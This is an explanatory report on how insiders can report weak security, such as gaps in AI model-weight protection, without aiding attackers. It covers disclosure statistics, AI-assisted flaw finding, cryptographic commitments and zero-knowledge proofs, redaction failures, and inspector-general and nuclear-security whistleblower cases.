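Attacks on a software flaw increase in the short run after someone publishes it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Arora and colleagues, which found that attacks became more frequent after either the disclosure of a flaw or the release of a fix. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes research on 18 flaws that attackers were using before anyone disclosed them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy didn't protect the early victims, but the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold after disclosure.

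Publicly disclosing a flaw also speeds up its repair. Arora and three colleagues found in 2010 that the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. The balance between the two effects depends on how quickly users install the fix.

Figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws are less reliable than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 3,164 flaws with public attack code, in which the code appeared a median of 2 days after disclosure but a mean of 91 days. A few very slow cases raise the mean, so a writer can make attackers seem fast or slow by choosing which average to report. The dates are also unreliable. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own records of 3,758 exploited flaws, most of the dates given for the first attack were the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, and more than 1,000 fell on days when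 someone had added or imported a backlog. One data source had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, which affected 40% of the attack dates in a first measurement. The ten-hour figure in *Closing the AI Security Gap* may have similar problems.

Mosk's own study covers Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. The firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so attackers apparently weren't using the extra flaws. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because only 13 firms had access. His estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a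 moderate increase. The study supports finding and repairing flaws early, but it doesn't show that publishing an unrepaired flaw is safe.

AI has also made attacks cheaper. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model turned a public bug report into a working attack in half a day for less than $1,000. A public repair can also reveal a flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with public repairs and found that in 97.1% of cases the repaired code appeared before the official disclosure, by a median of 18 days. An attacker with a capable model can use that time to work out what the repair fixed.

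People now find flaws faster than they repair them, at least in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of repairs for 629. Mosk found no slowdown at the large firms, which have more staff.

A partial description of a weakness is now more dangerous, because an AI model can supply much of what the insider left out. But keeping quiet also protects less than it did, because the same model may find the weakness without a hint. Partial descriptions are probably the greater danger for a company's private systems, where an outsider has no code to search, while silence is probably the greater danger for widely used software the company depends on.

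Publishing the location of a weakness in a company's private systems would help attackers, as it would for ordinary software. Nobody outside the company can install a fix, so the only benefit of publishing the location would be to put pressure on the company, and a warning that leaves out the location can also do that.

### Proving a claim without revealing it

A company can easily deny a warning that leaves out the details. The simplest way for an insider to be believed anyway is to tell an investigator which records to obtain. In the example, an investigator who has the review's reference number can ask for the review, count the accounts again and compare the results. The evidence comes from the company's own files, so nobody has to rely on the engineer's word.

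This has almost no downside, but it works only if the recipient has the power to demand the records. A board has that power over its own company, but a reporter doesn't, and an inspector general usually doesn't when the gap affects only a private company's research systems. The records must also still exist, which is why the annex lists the logs to preserve.

Witnesses can fill some of the gaps in the records. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) is a letter to the leaders of a Senate subcommittee on behalf of a former FBI analyst, who alleges that the bureau investigated people solely for protesting. It gives approximate dates, meetings and the names or roles of officials, so the senators know whom to question. Fields also says that supervisors encouraged staff not to put things in writing. If she is right, witnesses may be the best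 evidence available.

A cryptographic commitment lets an author keep a document secret and later prove what it said and when it was written. The author runs the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or find a different file that matches it. The author publishes the string or gives it to someone trustworthy, who records the date. If the author later releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A short, predictable document needs random text added before hashing, or an outsider could run guesses through the function until one matched.

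Carlini and colleagues used commitments for flaws they couldn't yet describe, acknowledging that some of their claims were otherwise hard to verify. They promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of more than 7,000 commitments and reveals the details in stages. Before the software's maintainers hear about a flaw, readers see only the commitment string and a date. After the report, Anthropic adds the flaw's status and a severity assessment. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

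Anthropic warns that the ledger's dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the string. An insider who wants a convincing date should therefore leave the string with someone independent, such as a lawyer. If the company later said that nobody had warned it, the engineer in the example could show that the annex existed in September, but not that anything in it was true or that anyone at the company had read it. The engineer would also need the exact file to still be available. Keeping it at home creates another copy to steal, while leaving it in the company's reporting system means relying on the company to preserve it.

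### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment. It convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing about the evidence beyond what the claim implies. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to software flaws to help people who must choose between telling the public, which endangers users, and telling only the maker, who may do nothing.

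The person who found the flaw and the person checking the claim both start with a public copy of the program. The Cheesecloth software converts it into a huge set of equations that have a solution only if some input makes the program misbehave in a specified way. The finder knows such an input and keeps it secret. Their computers then exchange messages until the checker is satisfied that the finder has a solution, without learning what it is.

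Cuéllar and colleagues tested this on three flaws that developers had already fixed. The proof for a flaw in a small image converter took under four minutes, and one for FFmpeg, a widely used video program, took 1 hour and 22 minutes. The proof for Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from servers running the OpenSSL security software, took nearly 37 hours on a 128-core machine, and the two sides exchanged 460 gigabytes of data. The proofs hid how to trigger the flaw and its exact place in the code, but they still revealed which program was vulnerable, the broad type of flaw and a limit on how many steps it took to trigger.

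Later work has extended the idea to programs that run on blockchains. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that a finder could prove that a sequence of transactions drains a program's funds while revealing only the state of the blockchain before and after. Because the proof uses the same rules as the real blockchain, a valid one guarantees that the attack would work there. This suits bug bounties, where a finder wants payment but fears that someone else will use the attack first.

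In March 2026, Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). Google kept its design for the attack secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that the design worked.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited errors in Google's checking program to forge a proof of a better design, which supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google corrected the program, and its scientific claims still stood. But people who accept such a proof are trusting the software that checks it, and few of them can inspect that software themselves.

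The secret also didn't last. Karetnikov (2026), in *PQC*, quotes a Google team post saying that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had published a design that needed similar resources almost exactly two months after the proof. He had read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest. Craig Gidney, a team member, wrote that they hadn't expected the proofs to survive the year. He called secrets "contagious" because the techniques that improve one design also improve others, so keeping one secret means keeping more. Algorithmic secrets at AI companies may be similar, since a rival who knows a method works has a good reason to look for it.

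Zero-knowledge proofs are poorly suited to the engineer's complaint. Cheesecloth requires a public program, but the company's access system is private. The engineer could prove that a list contains more than 300 accounts, but not that the list is genuine, unless the company had signed it with a cryptographic key. Nor could the engineer use such a proof to show that a manager heard the warning in January and did nothing.

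The company is better placed to use such a proof than the engineer. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets the owner of a secret system prove that it obeys a public rule. An AI company might one day use something similar to show a regulator that its software never gives one person sole control over copying the weights. The regulator would still have to check that the company was running the software it had described.

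An annex that identifies the records, together with a commitment that fixes the annex's date, is probably both the easiest combination to produce and the most useful for a complaint like the engineer's.

### Failed redactions and copied files

Writing a new summary is safer than blacking out the sensitive parts of a detailed document, because blacking out text often fails to hide it. In 2009 the Transportation Security Administration posted an airport screening manual online with black boxes over the sensitive passages, but the words were still in the file, and readers could copy them into another document. Lawyers for Paul Manafort, a former chairman of Donald Trump's campaign, made the same mistake in a court filing in January 2019, and reporters read the hidden passages that day.

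Even a technically sound redaction can reveal too much through what it leaves in. The published copy of the Fields letter omits some colleagues' names but keeps phrases such as "her supervisor", which former co-workers could probably match to a person. The length of a gap can reveal a short name, which is why Gladstone AI randomised the gaps in its study. Electronic files may also contain the author's name, earlier drafts and comments. Writing a summary from scratch in a new file avoids most of these problems because the file never contained the sensitive text.

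Copying company files is the riskiest way to support a complaint about weight security. A copy on a phone or home computer puts the exploitable detail where the company can't protect it and a thief can reach it more easily. The files are also likely to contain secrets unrelated to the complaint. The company may treat the copying as theft, as OpenAI's policy does unless the law protects the copying.

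Documents persuade people, as the leaked OpenAI agreements did. Those agreements restricted criticism, so leaking them didn't help anyone steal a model, but leaking a list of the accounts that can read a model's weights might. The engineer in the example can get most of the benefit of sharing the review by giving an investigator its reference number. If the engineer fears the company will delete the review, a lawyer or the investigator can demand that the company preserve it.

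## Whether inspectors general pass complaints on

An insider who has sent an inspector general a summary and a restricted annex must wait for officials to investigate the complaint or forward it to Congress. Three well-known complaints, from 2002, 2019 and 2025, give some idea of what can happen, though none came from an AI company. The people who made them still ran into trouble, despite knowing the secrecy rules far better than most AI engineers would.

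### The Trailblazer complaint of 2002

Around 2000, the NSA needed a new way to sort the growing volume of internet traffic it collected. A small in-house team had built a cheap prototype called ThinThread, but the agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger programme that outside contractors would build. In September 2002, three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting public money on Trailblazer. Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA as a House intelligence committee staffer, signed the complaint with them.

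The complaint contained the accusation, but the auditors got much of the detail later, from interviews and documents. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive who had not signed the complaint, became one of their main sources. The inspector general's office decided whether to open an audit and how long to spend on it, and no law set a deadline.

The audit took 27 months, and its report, dated December 2004, largely supported the complaint. It concluded that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" and might end up with a less capable system that cost more and arrived later. Many interviewees asked the auditors to withhold their names for fear of reprisal. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most press estimates. The public didn't see the audit until 2011, and most of the text was blacked out.

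By 2006, Drake was also talking to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun about waste at the agency. He has always said he gave her nothing classified. The FBI was then looking for the source of a different story, the New York Times' December 2005 report that the NSA was monitoring Americans' communications without warrants. In July 2007, agents searched the homes of all four people who had signed the Trailblazer complaint, and in November they searched Drake's. Prosecutors never charged the four.

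In April 2010, a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping secret documents at home. His lawyers argued that some of the papers related to his work with the auditors. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding authorised use of a government computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and criticised the government for taking two and a half years after the search to charge him.

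John Crane, a senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had revealed Drake's role in the audit to the Justice Department and destroyed records that could have helped his defence. The Guardian published Crane's account in 2016, three years after he was forced out of the office. Also in 2016, the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower cases, found his allegations serious enough to require an investigation. If Crane was right, the office helped to prosecute a source it had promised to protect, but he had a grievance against his former employer, and his word alone doesn't settle the matter.

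The complaint already named the four people who signed it, so Drake had more to lose than they did if the auditors exposed him. Before handing over an annex, an AI company employee in his position might reasonably ask the inspector general's office who else will learn where it came from.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer sent a complaint about President Trump to Michael Atkinson, then the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The officer alleged that Trump had used his office to seek foreign help in the 2020 election, partly by pressing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden during a phone call in July. The officer had not witnessed most of the events and relied on accounts from more than half a dozen US officials.

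The officer wrote the main complaint as an unclassified letter to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees, and put the classified material in a separate appendix. Atkinson met his deadline, but Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, then held the complaint back.

| Date in 2019 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 0 | The officer files the complaint |
| 26 August | 14 | Atkinson finds it urgent and apparently credible, and sends it to Maguire |
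| 2 September | 21 | Maguire's deadline for forwarding it passes |
| 3 September | 22 | The Justice Department advises that it is not an urgent concern |
| 9 September | 28 | Atkinson tells the committees that a complaint exists, without describing it |
| 25 September | 44 | The committees receive the complaint |
| 26 September | 45 | The House committee publishes the letter |

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, reasoned that an urgent concern had to involve an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. It concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and a diplomatic phone call is not an intelligence activity. Atkinson disagreed because the Director's responsibilities included protecting elections from foreign interference.

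In October, nearly 70 inspectors general signed a letter asking the department to withdraw or change its opinion. They argued that Congress had given the decision to the inspector general, and that potential whistleblowers would stay silent if other officials could overrule that decision. Congress later confirmed that the decision belongs to the inspector general.

Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed. The House committee issued a subpoena, newspapers reported what the complaint was about, and the White House relented after six weeks. Separating the classified material probably made the release much easier, since the letter needed few redactions. An employee reporting a security gap would also benefit from separating classified material, although a complaint about an AI company is unlikely to attract as much political pressure.

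The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him the following February. In April 2020 Trump fired Atkinson, telling Congress he no longer had full confidence in him.

Tulsi Gabbard, who became Director in 2025, reopened the dispute in April 2026 by releasing interview records and transcripts of Atkinson's closed testimony. ODNI's press release *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026) accused him of pursuing a political goal. It said that he had interviewed only four people, none with first-hand knowledge of the call: the complainant, a friend of the complainant and two character witnesses. Atkinson knew that a record of the call existed but never asked for it. The complainant had also failed to tell his investigators about an earlier conversation with Democratic staff on the House committee, and admitted this only in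 October 2019.

Some of this criticism is fair. Asking for the call record would have been an obvious step, even if the White House had refused, and the complainant should have mentioned the conversation. But the law gave Atkinson 14 days to judge whether the complaint appeared credible, and didn't require him to prove it. The call record that the White House released in September 2019 confirmed the complaint's second-hand account that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Biden. An AI company employee may also have to rely on second-hand accounts, because companies restrict who can see their most sensitive systems.

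ODNI also objected that Atkinson had ignored the Justice Department's opinion when he told the committees that the complaint existed. If he had not told them, the complaint might have stayed with Maguire indefinitely.

Two days later, Gabbard's office confirmed that it had asked the Justice Department to investigate Atkinson and the complainant, according to The Standing's *DNI Gabbard sends DOJ criminal referrals targeting Trump-impeachment whistleblower* (2026). The website added that the published documents contained no direct evidence of a crime. Even if the request leads to no charges, it shows future complainants that the government may try to prosecute them more than six years after they use the official route.

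### The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

Gabbard was the subject of the complaint that took longest to reach Congress. An intelligence agency employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed, for similar reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit group representing the employee, gives the most detailed public chronology in its letter *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), which quotes at length from a letter that Inspector General Christopher Fox sent to the intelligence committees.

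| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint |
| 21 May | The employee completes the filing, adding evidence that investigators had asked for |
| 4 June | Acting Inspector General Tamara Johnson finds that the allegations would be urgent if true, but can't tell whether they are credible |
| 6 June | The employee asks for security guidance on contacting the committees, and Johnson's office asks Gabbard's lawyers for it |
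| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the claim about the restricted report not credible; she still can't assess the claim about the unreported crime |
| 21 November | The employee's lawyers ask Gabbard for the guidance directly |
| 2 February 2026 | The inspector general makes the complaint available to the Gang of Eight |

The Gang of Eight received the complaint 257 days after the employee completed it. The group, which sees the government's most restricted material, consists of the party leaders of both chambers of Congress and the heads of both intelligence committees. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the committees, said the delay was more than nine months, which is correct only if counted from the one-page filing in April.

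Johnson made her first decision on the fourteenth day, as the law required. If she had found the complaint credible, Gabbard would have had seven days to forward it, and it would have reached the committees by about 11 June. Because Johnson had not found it credible, the employee had to contact the committees directly, but first needed security guidance from Gabbard, who had no legal deadline for giving it.

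Gabbard was therefore right about the law when she said that the 21-day timetable didn't apply (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, 2026). But the employee's right to reach the committees did not depend on Johnson's view of the evidence, and Fox wrote that Johnson's second decision "had no legal effect" on that right. Under the seven-day limit that S. 4615 proposes, the employee could have gone to the committees in mid-June 2025 without the guidance.

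A delay this long would be much more dangerous if the complaint were about an open security gap, because a thief would have more than eight months to find the gap.

### Who delayed the 2025 complaint

Fox took office in October 2025. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) gives his account of the delay. His office had asked Gabbard's staff for guidance at least once a month since June. When he arrived, her general counsel told him that the complaint's complicated classification had caused the delay. When he met Gabbard in December, she said she had been unaware of the problem and would provide guidance as soon as practicable. Fox also blamed the autumn government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

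Gabbard has said that she knew about the complaint in June but thought the matter had ended when Johnson found it not credible. That is consistent with what she told Fox if she knew about the complaint but not the outstanding request for guidance. In the letter his office published, Sen. Mark R. Warner and Himes wrote that she had blamed her former acting general counsel, Charles Newman, for never telling her. If so, his failure to tell her was enough to delay a complaint about her for half a year.

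She also denied hiding the complaint in a safe. She said she had never possessed it, and that the inspector general had to keep it in a safe because of its contents. She said she first saw it in January 2026, when she reviewed it to decide how to share it. Warner told NBC News he thought she had tried to "bury" it.

Critics have questioned the independence of the inspector general's office. On 9 May 2025, between the employee's first filing and the completed one, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, there. He continued to report to her, according to a Washington Post story that Whistleblower Aid quotes. Her press secretary said Kirk had found evidence of deliberate politicisation by the existing team. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called Kirk a "mole" and pointed out that Fox had been an aide to Gabbard.

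No public evidence shows that Kirk handled the complaint or slowed it down. Fox did not consistently act as a loyal aide would. He wrote that he would probably not have found the complaint urgent, which would have ended the employee's route to Congress, but he accepted Johnson's decision, kept asking for the guidance and delivered the complaint. Still, the arrangement gave Gabbard an adviser in the office examining a complaint about her, which future complainants will have noticed.

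### The dispute over what the employee wrote

Gabbard argued that the employee had caused much of the difficulty by putting highly sensitive information in the complaint. She said the employee could have referred to the intelligence report instead and kept the complaint at a lower classification. Her general counsel said the employee had taken an "unprecedented step" by putting the intelligence in the intake form.

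The employee's lawyers disagree. They say the first filing was a single page, something like a summary, and deliberately contained no compartmented information, classified material that only people on a special access list may see. In their account, the employee didn't know who in the inspector general's office would read the form. Investigators then asked for the evidence, the equivalent of the annex, and told the employee where and how to submit it.

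Neither side has published the form, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Fox confirmed that the material was exceptionally sensitive. Only one earlier urgent-concern complaint in his office's history, in 2020, had contained information so sensitive that it had to be hand-delivered to Congress. He wrote that the agency that produced the intelligence report would normally describe such material only to the Gang of Eight, and only aloud.

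If the one-page version exists as the lawyers describe it, the inspector general's office could have asked permission to send that page ahead of the evidence. The page might still have been classified, but far more people in Congress could have read it. Someone reporting a gap in model weight security could reduce the same risk by marking the summary and annex as separate documents and asking the recipient in writing never to merge them. An official could still treat the two as one file, but there would be a record of who combined them.

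### Guidance, privilege and redactions

Gabbard and the employee's lawyers also disagreed about whether she had provided the security guidance. Gabbard said she acted immediately after hearing about the problem in December. According to Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), the lawyers learned on 3 February 2026 that she had given guidance to the inspector general, but they had received none themselves.

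The two sides seem to mean different things by "guidance." Gabbard's instructions let Fox deliver the complaint to eight members of Congress, who had to return it after reading it and could not take notes. The employee wanted instructions for meeting the intelligence committees in person, as the law describes. Gabbard's general counsel replied that her office had satisfied its duty to notify Congress, and that the employee could still tell Congress that a complaint existed. The employee's lawyers answered that this separate right didn't replace the right to submit the complaint.

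On 9 February, the general counsel warned the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, that he and his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material to lawmakers. According to Newsday, the general counsel added that they might have other ways to appear before Congress, but that this wasn't one of them. Bakaj had offered the committees an unclassified briefing and asked for access to the classified material, noting that he was eligible for Top Secret information. Two days later, he threatened to sue if the guidance didn't arrive by 13 February.

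The members of the Gang of Eight who read the complaint couldn't determine whether it was true either. Warner said the redactions made the allegations hard to evaluate. Some members then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, and Gabbard's office said it couldn't provide an unredacted copy because of executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications, usually with close advisers, from Congress.

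Warner and Himes called the use of privilege over such a report unprecedented. On 24 February they asked Gabbard whether the president himself had asserted it, and if so, when and why. According to press accounts they could not confirm, the report concerned an intercepted conversation about the president's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. They argued that privilege could not apply in that case because Kushner was not a senior official. Gabbard's office told Nextgov/FCW that all her actions were lawful (*Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*, 2026).

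Republicans on the committees supported her. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate committee, said her office had handled the material lawfully and that the complaint looked like an attempt to undermine the president. The committees' majorities decide whether to issue subpoenas or hold hearings, so the two Democrats could do little more than write letters.

Gabbard left office in June 2026 with the dispute apparently unresolved. Reed (2026) reported in *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications* that Bill Pulte became acting Director on 19 June. There seems to be no public record that the employee received the guidance, met the committees or went to court, or that the Gang of Eight saw the full intelligence report. Any of these might have happened in secret.

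### How many complaints reach Congress

Urgent-concern complaints are rare. Fox (2026) told the House intelligence committee in June, in his *Statement for the Record*, that his office had received 52 over the previous five fiscal years, about ten a year. He did not say how many had reached Congress. He had reviewed how the office handled them and found "systemic delays and coordination problems."

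The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community gives the outcomes for October 2025 to March 2026, when it received seven.

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Not urgent and not apparently credible | 3 |
| Complainant not eligible to use the procedure | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |
| Still open | 1 |
| Sent to the Director or to Congress | 0 |

Seven complaints are too few to establish how often inspectors general pass complaints on, and a good inspector general would reject some. One of the three rejected complaints was about the handling of an employment discrimination case, which clearly falls outside the definition of an urgent concern. The withdrawn complaint remains under review by other means.

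Fox's reasons for rejecting the other two are more troubling. In one, a former official had allegedly told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans. Fox found that no collection had taken place, witnesses contradicted the complainant and no records supported the allegation. In the other, staff at an agency had allegedly abused their authority. Fox wrote that the complainant had no first-hand knowledge of the staff's motives and was mostly speculating.

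These are mainly reasons to doubt that a complaint is true, but Fox used them to decide that it was not urgent. That finding closes the route to Congress. In 2025, Johnson had kept the two questions separate by first assuming the allegations were true. If other inspectors general adopt Fox's approach, employees with weak evidence will lose the right to have Congress judge that evidence.

An AI company employee on an intelligence contract can prepare for this by including facts the inspector general can check within 14 days, such as an access review and the number of accounts it found. A complaint that executives don't care about foreign spies would probably fail on these precedents, because it depends on the executives' motives.

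An agency that won't cooperate can leave an inspector general without enough time to investigate even a well-documented complaint. Fox described a complaint he received in January 2026 about an intelligence agency that had investigated members of the Director's staff without authority. He asked the agency and its own inspector general for their records. The agency's inspector general had begun reviewing the same matter eight days earlier, but replied that it knew of no relevant documents. Fox had to decide on the fourteenth day, without being confident that his team had the evidence it needed.

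### How many complaints investigators uphold

Most complaints that reach the office never become urgent concerns. Its hotline handled 1,177 new contacts in the six months to March 2026. Of these, 318 were complaints, and 52% of those were still open at the end of the period.

The office completed 11 investigations in that time and fully substantiated the allegations in two. In one, a contractor had helped others cheat on a professional certification. In the other, an employee had used a Top Secret computer system to promote a private business. Most of the cases that failed alleged reprisal, so these results are weak evidence of how the office would treat a complaint about poor security.

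Fox testified about a contractor who, in June 2021, searched the security files of 159 people without permission. The files listed foreign contacts and other personal details that a foreign intelligence service could use to choose whom to recruit. Fox's office had to wait 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, who left the intelligence community 15 months later. The contractor therefore remained an insider threat for more than two and a half years after the searches, although investigators knew whom they suspected.

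Fox used such cases to argue that his staff should have law enforcement powers, so he had a reason to choose cases that moved slowly. The cases still show that an inspector general can know about a security problem and be unable to remove it. An AI company that found an employee making similar searches could cut off the person's access the same day.

### Removals since 2025

Inspectors general can resist an agency head more easily than a company's compliance officer can resist a chief executive, but the president can dismiss them. On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them by email without giving Congress the notice or detailed reasons that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could give proper notice and fire them again.

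Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. His administration had also held back funding for their joint council, whose members had protested in 2019 against the Justice Department's opinion. In *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, Katz and Alms (2026) described cancelled reports and deleted web pages at inspectors general's offices and concluded that the government was getting less oversight.

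Those fired included Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office receives urgent concerns from NSA staff and contractors. In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to overhaul how the Pentagon handles complaints and said it would stop accepting anonymous ones. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties feared such moves would discourage whistleblowers.

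Storch's former office has still criticised the department's leaders since then. In December 2025 it found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon rules by using his personal phone and the messaging app Signal to share sensitive details of planned air strikes in Yemen. An official had accidentally added a magazine editor to the Signal group, and the editor published an account of it. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee then asked the office to investigate.

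## What happened when insiders reported weak security elsewhere

The complaints that reached inspectors general in 2002, 2019 and 2025 alleged waste, abuse of office and political interference. Other insiders have reported that something valuable was badly guarded, which is much closer to a complaint about model weights. Several of them went to an outside official, who referred the complaint back to the organisation it was about and asked it to investigate. A referral makes some sense because the organisation has the records and can fix the problem, but it also lets the organisation judge itself.

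### Mock attacks on nuclear weapons sites

Richard Levernier spent the six years before September 2001 testing how well the US Energy Department protected its nuclear weapons facilities. According to Vanity Fair's *Nuclear Insecurity* (2003), military commandos with harmless laser weapons attacked Los Alamos and nine other major sites once a year. They had to get in, seize plutonium or highly enriched uranium and escape. *Nuke Labs Flop Security Tests* (2003) reported Levernier as saying that the commandos succeeded in more than half of the tests at Los Alamos, sometimes without firing a shot because they met no guards.

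He took his concerns to the Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal employees. The office doesn't investigate them itself. If it finds a substantial likelihood that an employee is right, it must send the allegations to the head of the agency, who normally has 60 days to investigate and report back. The employee can comment on the agency's report. The Special Counsel then decides whether the findings look reasonable and sends everything to the president and Congress, but can't order the agency to fix anything.

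Levernier alleged that the facilities lacked explosives detectors the department's own rules required, that the mock attacks were poor tests, that the wider security programme had serious weaknesses, and that Los Alamos was at particular risk. The Energy Secretary assigned the investigation to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons sites. Its officials accepted that his description was partly accurate but didn't substantiate the allegations, and said his information was out of date.

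That last answer is hard for a former insider to refute, because someone who has lost access can't know what has changed. Levernier replied with findings from congressional auditors, the department's own inspector general, and an independent review by a retired admiral, Richard Mies. Because of these findings, the Special Counsel, Scott Bloch, doubted the department's confidence. In the Office of Special Counsel's *Questions Remain on Energy Department Response to Nuclear Facilities Security Deficiencies* (2006), he said he couldn't determine whether the department's findings were reasonable and called for continued oversight.

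The public already knew the broad result. *Championing Responsible National Security Policy*, a 2001 report by the Project On Government Oversight, put the failure rate above 50%, drawing on people who had run or taken part in the tests. Levernier went further by naming Los Alamos and mentioning missing guards, but he didn't publish a route to the plutonium.

Outside pressure seems to have achieved more than the referral did. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Government Reform Subcommittee*, Brian said that the Energy Secretary and his deputy began discussing security upgrades with her organisation in January 2004. By the end of 2005, the Energy Department had moved its most dangerous material out of one Los Alamos site whose security mock attackers had defeated.

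Levernier lost his security clearance in 2001 after he gave the press unclassified material without permission, and he could not do his job without it. He testified in February 2006 at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *National Security Whistleblowers in the Post-September 11th Era* (2006). The Reporters Committee's *Testimony Suggests Whistleblower Protection System Is Broken* (2006) described losing a clearance as the most common and effective reprisal that witnesses at the hearing reported.

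### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In 2007 Exelon operated the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and employed a contractor, Wackenhut, to guard it. That March a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later investigated how the NRC had handled his letter.

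The former manager wrote that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts took naps of ten minutes or more, and that colleagues woke them for radio checks. He believed Exelon and the NRC already knew. He said ordinary inspections and staff surveys had failed before, and proposed hidden cameras in the watchtowers and in the staging area, where guards who weren't on patrol waited in case of an attack. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut that the letter existed.

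Staff at the NRC's regional office met twice, decided that there was no immediate danger and referred the complaint to Exelon on 30 April. They didn't reveal the former manager's name or the existence of his letter. They passed on the allegations that guards were sleeping in the towers "and other areas" and feared retaliation, and that managers knew about the problem but weren't dealing with it properly. They left out the arrangement for answering radio checks and the suggestion to watch the staging area. The referral therefore alerted Exelon's managers to the accusation against them without telling the company's investigators where to look.

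Exelon assigned two investigators from its corporate staff, who didn't report to the plant's management. They checked records of working hours and interviewed five managers and nine guards, but never visited the staging area. None of the guards came from the shift at fault, which was off duty at the time. On 30 May Exelon told the NRC it couldn't substantiate any of the allegations. One of the investigators later said they might have worked differently if the regulator had given them more detail.

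The NRC's staff had reasons to question this answer. Exelon cited random observations of guards in the towers, but the staff thought it was practically impossible to observe a guard there without giving warning. An inspector made a phone call about the radio checks and was satisfied. On the day the NRC wrote to Exelon, four NRC inspectors began a week's security inspection at the plant, but nobody had asked them to look for sleeping guards. The regional office closed the case on 22 August.

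One of the guards had been filming his colleagues since March. On 10 September a reporter from the New York television station WCBS told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. He gave no further details that day, so the NRC had less information than it had received in March. It still treated the matter as potentially serious, told Exelon within hours and had its inspectors at the plant make unannounced checks. The inspector general criticised the regional office for responding so differently to two similar warnings.

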